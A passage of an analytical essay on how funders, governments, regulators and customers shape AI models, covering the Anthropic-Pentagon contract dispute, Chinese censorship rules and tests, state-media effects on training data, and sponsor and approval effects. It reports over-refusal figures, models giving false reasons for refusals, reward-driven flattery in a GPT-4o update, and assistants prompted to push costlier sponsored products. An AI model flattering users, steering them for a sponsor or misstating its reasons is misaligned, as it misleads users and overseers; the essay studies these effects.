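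Comparing two Anthropic products gives firmer evidence, because the company made Claude for ordinary customers and Claude Gov for national security agencies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes their differences in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

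The usage rules also differed. By January 2026, the policy for the department's suppliers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The customer can explain the differences between the two versions, but talent and equipment can't, because one company made both at about the same time. The court's description doesn't indicate that the architectures differed, so the comparison supports the prediction that a funder's mission appears mainly in a system's assumptions about its users.

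The assumption is not unique to military work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and other companies to make the model suitable for the agency's work. An epidemiologist presumably has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, just as an intelligence analyst has good reasons to ask about bombs. Claude Gov may differ from the consumer product more because its users are believed to be vetted professionals than because it is meant for war.

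The order also helps answer whether military requirements can outlast a particular model. A deployed Claude model does not change and Anthropic cannot alter it remotely, so the company has to train a replacement to change its behaviour. The department and the companies that host the model test each new version before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks. If any military requirements do persist, these tests are the most likely reason, because a new supplier would have to pass them too. But the order does not show that Anthropic trained Claude to do well on them.

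### Two restrictions and two courts

In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them. It kept the prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it, and the prohibition on mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that the law had not anticipated what AI could do in that area. It also said that giving up these limits would betray the company's founding purpose.

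In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, a legal designation meant to protect military systems from sabotage, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both dangerous and indispensable.

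Anthropic refused, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The disputed limits were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see the department's prompts. The dispute was therefore more about the terms of sale than about anything built into Claude, although the government sometimes argued otherwise.

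The courts have disagreed. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The day after the formal designation, its chief negotiator, Emil Michael, had also written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". To Lin, it looked as if the customer had relabelled a dispute over terms as a security risk.

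A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for the department to act after Anthropic refused the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. That concern about model behavior applies to any developer that trains its models to decline some orders.

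Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar panel decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic remains excluded from military contracts for now.

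Anthropic's refusal is the strongest evidence that a company's stated mission can influence its decisions. Hegseth had spelled out the consequences before the company gave its final answer, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Taking such a stand would be an expensive and uncertain way to win over customers and employees. The mission belonged to Anthropic's founders, who keep control through their special share, and not to the investors who supplied the money.

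### Replacing a supplier

The department did not need to change Claude to get what it wanted, because it could buy from other companies. In May 2026 it signed agreements to use their technology on classified networks. DW counted seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) listed eight, adding Oracle, and complained that the department had disclosed virtually nothing about the terms. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether these suppliers accepted every lawful use or negotiated their own limits.

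This is the selection that Forman described in physics, except that the department chooses among suppliers instead of research proposals. It can end up with models that fit its mission without persuading any developer to change a model.

Michael told reporters that by September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael also said that users of Maven, a system that helps select targets, had found newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, and xAI's Grok faster than either. But Michael was an official defending the change, and gave no measurements.

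Military versions of these products have also reached ordinary staff. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported their arrival on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, at the end of August. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* describes ChatGPT Mil as an assistant for daily work and Grok for Government as a way to raise productivity. An office worker at an insurance company might want the same things, and the "warfighter" label may have little more effect on these products than "command and control" had on Project MAC.

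One official told Vincent that twenty minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. These limits probably come from the department's network rules rather than its purpose in buying AI. As with Livermore's lease terms, a customer's procedures can do more than its mission to shape what people use.

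The department is unlikely to shape any model much if it can replace one with another within months. Its tests and standard contract clauses are more durable. If officials follow Hegseth's order to put the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, the clause could outlast several generations of models.

### China's rules and China's chips

A government can also impose its purposes on AI systems it doesn't fund. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China, whoever finances them. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit them from generating content such as encouragement to overthrow the state.

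A technical standard sets a test for this. The provider prepares one set of questions that its model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. With 500 questions in each set, a model that refused 480 of the first and 20 of the second would pass. A model that refused all 1,000 would fail, so a developer cannot comply simply by making the model overcautious.

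The Pentagon's disputed clause and the Chinese standard both make refusals a measure of success, though in different directions. This further supports the prediction that official purposes appear in measures, but it is weak evidence for any claim about funding, because the Chinese rule binds a private start-up as firmly as a state laboratory. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, grew out of a hedge fund. If its public chatbot avoids a political subject, the regulator is the likely cause, and the hedge fund's profit motive explains only why the company obeys.

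Chip policy bears more directly on the technical design of AI systems. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Beijing encourages Chinese companies to use domestic ones. When DeepSeek released its V3.1 model in August 2025, it said it had used a number format suited to the upcoming generation of Chinese chips. The format stores each number in eight bits and gives each block of numbers a shared scale that must be a power of two, so hardware can apply the scale by adjusting an exponent instead of doing a full multiplication.

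By December 2026, DeepSeek was running a substantial share of the live traffic for a later model, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). This qualifies the prediction about architecture, because the US and Chinese governments affected low-level design by changing which hardware engineers could buy, without funding or specifying the model. Their influence may have been small, however, since Nvidia's newer chips support scales of the same kind and a company with no need of Huawei could have made the same choice.

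DeepSeek's software for Ascend chips is more likely to last. Once engineers have written and tested code for one kind of chip, staying with it takes less work than switching to another, even if the export rules change. American weapons designers kept their old programs for similar reasons, and so favoured computers that could run them.

### A model paid for by the Swiss public

Apertus is a useful comparison because public institutions funded it and its makers did not have to sell it. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

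Apertus has a conventional design. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all commercial language models, with some changes to its training method and internal functions that any company could copy. If public money had led to a distinct architecture, one would expect to see it in Apertus.

The rules for training data differ more. Websites can publish a file asking automated programs not to collect their pages. The Apertus team applied those requests retroactively, removing pages collected before the owners had objected. A company competing for the best score has little reason to discard usable text. To make the model less likely to repeat long passages word for word, the team also ignored a small share of the words when calculating the model's errors during training.

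Language coverage is the design choice in Apertus that most clearly matches the funder's mission. The team included more than 1,000 languages, among them Swiss German and Romansh, a national language of Switzerland with roughly 60,000 speakers. About 40 per cent of the training data was not in English. Few businesses would pay much for a model that can process Romansh, but a federal institution has an obvious reason to want one.

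The model's openness is less distinctive. The team published its parameters, its training code, the means of reconstructing the data and versions saved during training. DeepSeek and Meta have also released parameters, but not their full training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit organisation, had already released models with their data and code. A charitable funder can therefore produce much the same openness as a public one, and neither needs to protect a product.

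Regulation also complicates the comparison. The Apertus team designed its data rules to meet Swiss law and the European Union's transparency requirements, which companies that sell in Europe must meet too. The team went further than many companies by applying website owners' opt-outs to data collected before they opted out, but it is uncertain how much of this came from a public mission and how much from lawyers' advice.

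Apertus was also far smaller than the best commercial models of its time, so it cannot show what a publicly financed frontier model would look like. A government that spent tens of billions of dollars on such a model might demand a return, in exports or military use. The laboratory might then find it harder to discard data or work on Romansh.

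## Tests of released models

Documents record what funders and developers wanted from a model, but not how closely the model matches it. Testers can check this by giving the same prompts to models with different backers and comparing the answers. Some developers also release the base model, the version from before post-training, so testers can compare it with the finished assistant to see what post-training changed.

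Such tests are cheap, and researchers have run many of them. Explaining the differences they find is much harder.

### Language, law and money

Suppose a tester asks two models the same 100 questions about Chinese politics. One from a Chinese state laboratory refuses 42 of them, and one from a private American company refuses 5. State funding might explain the gap, but the laboratory also trained its model mostly on Chinese text and had to follow China's content rules regardless of who funded it. Comparing these two models cannot separate the three possible causes, but adding two more models could, as in this invented example.

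| Model's maker | Main training language | Bound by China's content rules? | Funder | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | English | No | Private | 5 |
| Taiwanese company | Chinese | No | Private | 10 |
| Chinese start-up | Chinese | Yes | Private | 40 |
| Chinese state laboratory | Chinese | Yes | State | 42 |

Each row of the table differs from the one above it in only one column. The language adds 5 refusals, the content rules add 30 and state funding adds 2, so the funder explains very little of the gap.

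Real models differ in size, age and quality, so a tester needs several in each row. Mainland and Taiwanese text also differ, partly because censors have removed so much from the mainland's internet. Some of the 30 extra refusals could therefore come from the training text rather than from anything the start-up did to comply. It also helps to test every model in both English and Chinese, since its answers may differ between the two.

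### Do models share their makers' politics?

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as it supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate how the writer probably viewed the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They used this indirect method because models answer direct questions about their opinions erratically.

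Buyl and colleagues tagged the figures with 61 labels, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the scores for each label. The results varied with the language of the question and the region the model came from. American models asked in English were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models asked in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Language, law and company all differ between the two groups, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of funding.

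Comparisons within one country are more useful. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance, although both companies are American and the questions were in English. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. No obvious difference in mission or investors explains this grouping. In China, Baidu's model was more supportive of Chinese values and policies than Alibaba's. Buyl and colleagues think this is because Baidu sells mainly at home and Alibaba wants to compete abroad. If so, customers influenced this difference more than owners did.

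Teuken, a small German model, is a better example of a mission that shows in a model's behaviour. Its developers wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and its answers in French and Spanish were among the most progressive of the models tested.

Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most developers reveal too little about how they build their models. But their list of models would allow a good test of funding, because it includes models from Sberbank, a bank that the Russian state controls, and Yandex, a private company. Both build models under Russian law and mainly for Russian speakers. Buyl and colleagues pooled the Russian models in their regional comparison, which hides any difference between the two companies' models. The data are public, so someone could still look for one.

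### Before and after post-training

*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base models with their finished versions, using politicians' social media posts to draw out political stances. In all three model families, the finished versions gave neutral answers more often.

| Models | Neutral answers before post-training | Neutral answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Meta's Llama | 0% | 11.4% |
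| Alibaba's Qwen | 5.1% | 16.2% |

The paper suggests that developers may be encouraging neutrality. All three companies want customers of all political views, so the profit motive could explain the change. But developers also copy each other's training methods, and a publicly funded laboratory might want a neutral assistant too. Running the same test on Apertus, the Swiss public model, before and after its post-training would help separate these explanations.

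A model that gives neutral answers may still have political associations. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 with its base model and concluded that post-training left the partisan structure inside the model intact. If this is true of other models, a company's preference for neutrality may have only a shallow effect on them, which later training could remove.

### Governments that paid for nothing

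A government can influence a model by filling the internet with text, even if it doesn't fund or regulate the model's developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence in six studies, most of them about China.

The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages that matched state-coordinated news. This news consisted of newspaper articles that China's Publicity Department had scripted and articles from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part of the collection. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent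 of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this material in place.

The researchers then gave Meta's Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese text, further training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model to nearly 80 per cent of 144 questions about China, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the training had no effect. Unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web text both had smaller effects. The experiment shows that the text alone can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed those of commercial models, whose developers mix state media with far more material of other kinds.

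Waight and colleagues compared commercial models' answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into the same language. For 70 prompts about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese-language prompt as more favourable to the Chinese government 75 per cent of the time. For 191 prompts on other subjects, they picked it about half the time, so answers to Chinese-language prompts were not more positive in general. When another AI model judged the answers, the figure for questions about China ranged from 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88 per cent for Claude Opus.

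The pattern extends beyond China. In 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language than in English where the press was less free. Messing, who co-wrote the study, later repeated the main tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Messing took a job at Google DeepMind after the journal accepted the paper, as Waight and colleagues disclose on its companion website.

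Cultural differences between countries could also produce such a correlation, which is why the training experiment matters. The effect may be largest in languages with little other text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur. The Chinese government's treatment of Uyghurs is a sensitive subject.

The investors who paid for GPT and Claude presumably did not want more favorable answers about the Chinese Communist Party. A state's aims still influenced these models through text that their developers collected because it was free and plentiful. Anyone studying a funder's influence on a model's politics first has to account for this influence from the training data.

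### What Chinese models refuse

Messing's repeat of the tests also ranked nine current models by how favourable they were to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both English and Chinese. A Chinese developer may make a model more favourable to China than the training text alone would, though DeepSeek may also have used more Chinese text than its rivals.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, and asked most models the full set 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent.

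Pan and Xu found that about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models they checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, a Nobel Peace Prize winner who died as a prisoner of the Chinese state, as a Japanese scientist. Models also produce false statements about subjects that are poorly covered in their training data, so some of these errors may not be due to censorship.

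Pan and Xu tested three other explanations. Refusals were less common in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the training text were the whole cause, the refusals should have mostly disappeared in English. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. The Chinese models should have refused harmless questions too if they were simply less capable or built for customers with different tastes. The content rules are therefore the most likely main cause, although the study could not prove it.

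ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models and was the only one released before the rules took effect, which fits the legal explanation. But ChatGLM also had academic origins, so its backers differed from those of the other three. A company model released before the rules, or a university model released after them, would help show which difference mattered.

A developer can censor a model by training it to refuse or by putting a separate filter between it and the user. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers sent 646 sensitive topics and 20 ordinary ones to DeepSeek's R1 model through the company's own service. Sometimes they received only the error message "Content Exists Risk". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that filters in DeepSeek's official app can also interrupt or overwrite an answer. Downloading the model avoids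 these filters, but any censorship learned in training remains. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1's censorship appears in several languages and passes to other models that learn from its answers, which suggests that much of it comes from training.

Another test of how long a mark lasts is whether it passes to other models. Developers often train a cheaper model on a better one's answers, which is called distillation. *R1dacted* (2025) used more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censored and found that distilled models inherited the censorship imperfectly. More recently, the American company CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Its model did not inherit the censorship, according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026).

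CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it sells distilled models of its own, so it has some interest in showing that distillation is safe. It also built the new model for financial work. If the training examples contained little politics, the model had few chances to learn which topics DeepSeek's model would not discuss. Other groups have retrained R1 on factual answers to questions it used to refuse, which reduced the censorship while preserving the model's ability to reason. Censorship that reflects China's rules can therefore persist after another developer takes over the model, but only if that developer does not remove it.

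### The evaluator's mission

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The test used 190 questions, according to iHLS, a security news site. But TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, in one set of results, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in only 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones.

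In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. The funder and the law were the same in both languages, so neither can explain the gap alone. Moonshot could have produced it by concentrating on Chinese because China's regulator cares most about the public at home, or it could have arisen because Chinese training text contains more of the talking points.

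Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI's mission included evaluating Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. When the first results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. An agency with a different mission might have tested how often American models repeat U.S. government claims. CAISI's focus does not make its results wrong, and Pan and Xu, who work at universities, also found heavy censorship in Chinese models.

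The mission may have had more effect on what CAISI published. The centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release, but the results stayed inside the department for months, a former State Department official wrote in Just Security. In May 2026 CAISI published results on DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities and cost but not on censorship. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in a letter to Lutnick that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on censorship. He had a partisan reason to embarrass the administration, but anyone can easily confirm from the report that it has no censorship results.

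American developers also face pressure from their own government. According to *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission asked in July 2026 for comments on a proposed policy against companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in factual answers. Future tests that use American models as the neutral standard will have to account for such policies.

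Another evaluator, the Oversight Board, is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions with funding from the company, as The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* notes. In the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten models, nearly all American, for flyers and poems that criticised governments and leaders. On average the models refused 34 per cent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about five freer countries. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where the restrictive laws do not apply.

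The results for individual models make it hard to attribute refusals to any company's mission. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write three of five flyers against Xi Jinping and all five against the king of Cambodia. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write all five flyers against Xi but wrote all five against President Trump. With only five requests for each leader, one or two different answers would change these results noticeably. The board also reported an unfavorable result for its funder, Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick refused to write all five flyers against Xi.

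The models' advice against protesting in restrictive countries may also have come from general safety training meant to protect users, without any government influence. The responses usually cited legal danger or safety, not the merits of the government.

### Sponsors and makers

Commercial influence is easier to test, because a researcher can choose the sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave 23 leading models instructions that gently favoured a sponsored flight. Most recommended it, even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative.

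The 2026 paper repeated the work with ten open models and two from OpenAI, running each experiment 100 times on each model. It also examined ways a customer could resist, such as adding a short request for a table. The best countermeasure cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models and to zero in OpenAI's models.

These models were following instructions from the business that deployed them, as developers train them to do. The experiments therefore show that a company can turn many assistants against its customers' interests with a few sentences of instructions, but not that the models' makers built in a preference for sponsors. To detect such a preference, a tester would have to leave the sponsor out of the instructions and see whether the model still favoured companies that had paid its maker.

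*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment on shoppers instead of models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the products to be "sponsored". Some shoppers used an ordinary search page with those products near the top, some used a chatbot that listed them first in neutral words, and others used a chatbot instructed to persuade them to buy those products. Random selection meant that sponsored products were no better than the rest on average, so any share of purchases above 20 per cent must have come from the promotion or from chance. The design also separates the effect of a product's position from that of the conversation.

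Testing whether a chatbot favours its own maker requires a comparison with other companies' models. Suppose company A's model recommends A's software in 60 of 100 conversations. The software might be the best available. If models from companies B and C recommend it in 55, favouritism can explain very little of the result, but if they recommend it in only 20, favouritism is a more likely explanation. Even then, A may have trained its model on many of its own manuals without meaning to advertise.

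This kind of favouritism could also distort research, because many studies use one AI model to judge the answers of another. In their study of 37 countries, Waight and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge OpenAI's models and Claude Opus to judge Anthropic's. They reduced the risk by always having the judge compare two answers from the same model. The risk is greater in the study by Buyl and colleagues, where each model rated its own descriptions. A difference between two models could come from how the models described people or from how they used the rating scale.

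### How approval becomes flattery

Users can influence a model more directly than sponsors can, because developers train on users' reactions. The training usually has three steps. First, people compare pairs of answers, or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The developer then trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will approve of. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant to produce more of the answers the reward model scores highly.

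Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. An answer that points out the flaw would please 60 of 100 users, and a flattering one would please 70. If the reward depends only on approval, the flattering answer earns more. When this happens across thousands of conversations, flattery becomes an implicit objective.

Developers can add a second score, for example for accuracy, and combine the two:

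reward = w × approval + (1 − w) × accuracy

Here w is the weight on approval, between 0 and 1. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and the flattering one 0.4. With equal weights, the honest answer gets a reward of 0.75 and the flattering one 0.55. If the developer raises w to 0.9, the honest answer gets 0.63 and the flattering one 0.67. Training now favors the flattering answer, though the answers and users haven't changed.

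Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

The flattery came from using users' approval as the measure of success. Organisations with different missions could choose the same measure because it is cheap and easy to collect. A public health service that trained its assistant on patients' ratings, for example, would run the same risk. The case also fits a commercial mission, since a company that depends on subscribers has an obvious reason to care about approval, but OpenAI withdrew the update, which suggests it had not wanted this result.

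Matched prompts can detect this fault. A tester asks each factual question twice, once on its own and once after confidently stating a wrong answer, and counts how often the model changes a correct answer to agree. Running the test before and after training on ratings would show whether that training caused the fault.

### What the answers cannot show

If a model refuses a question, its developer may have removed the subject from the training data, trained the model to avoid it, added a hidden instruction or installed a filter. With a closed model, outsiders see only the final answer.

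The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations for their refusals are unreliable, however confident they sound. In its tests, some models refused to write flyers criticising Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, citing a supposed rule against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about President Trump.

Researchers can look inside an open model instead. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two models still differ, since these may trigger behavior that ordinary conversation never reveals. They tested the method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 518 groups of prompts, two of which were relevant to suspected censorship. It scored 0.54, against 0.16 for a random order, on a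 scale where 1 means the relevant groups are ranked first.

Testing a released model is a useful way to find subjects it treats unusually, but it can't identify who wanted the unusual treatment. One engineer might train a model to avoid a subject because a regulator demands it, another because investors fear a scandal, and a third because the answers seem dangerous. All three could use the same training examples and end up with the same model. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what instructions the engineers received and when.
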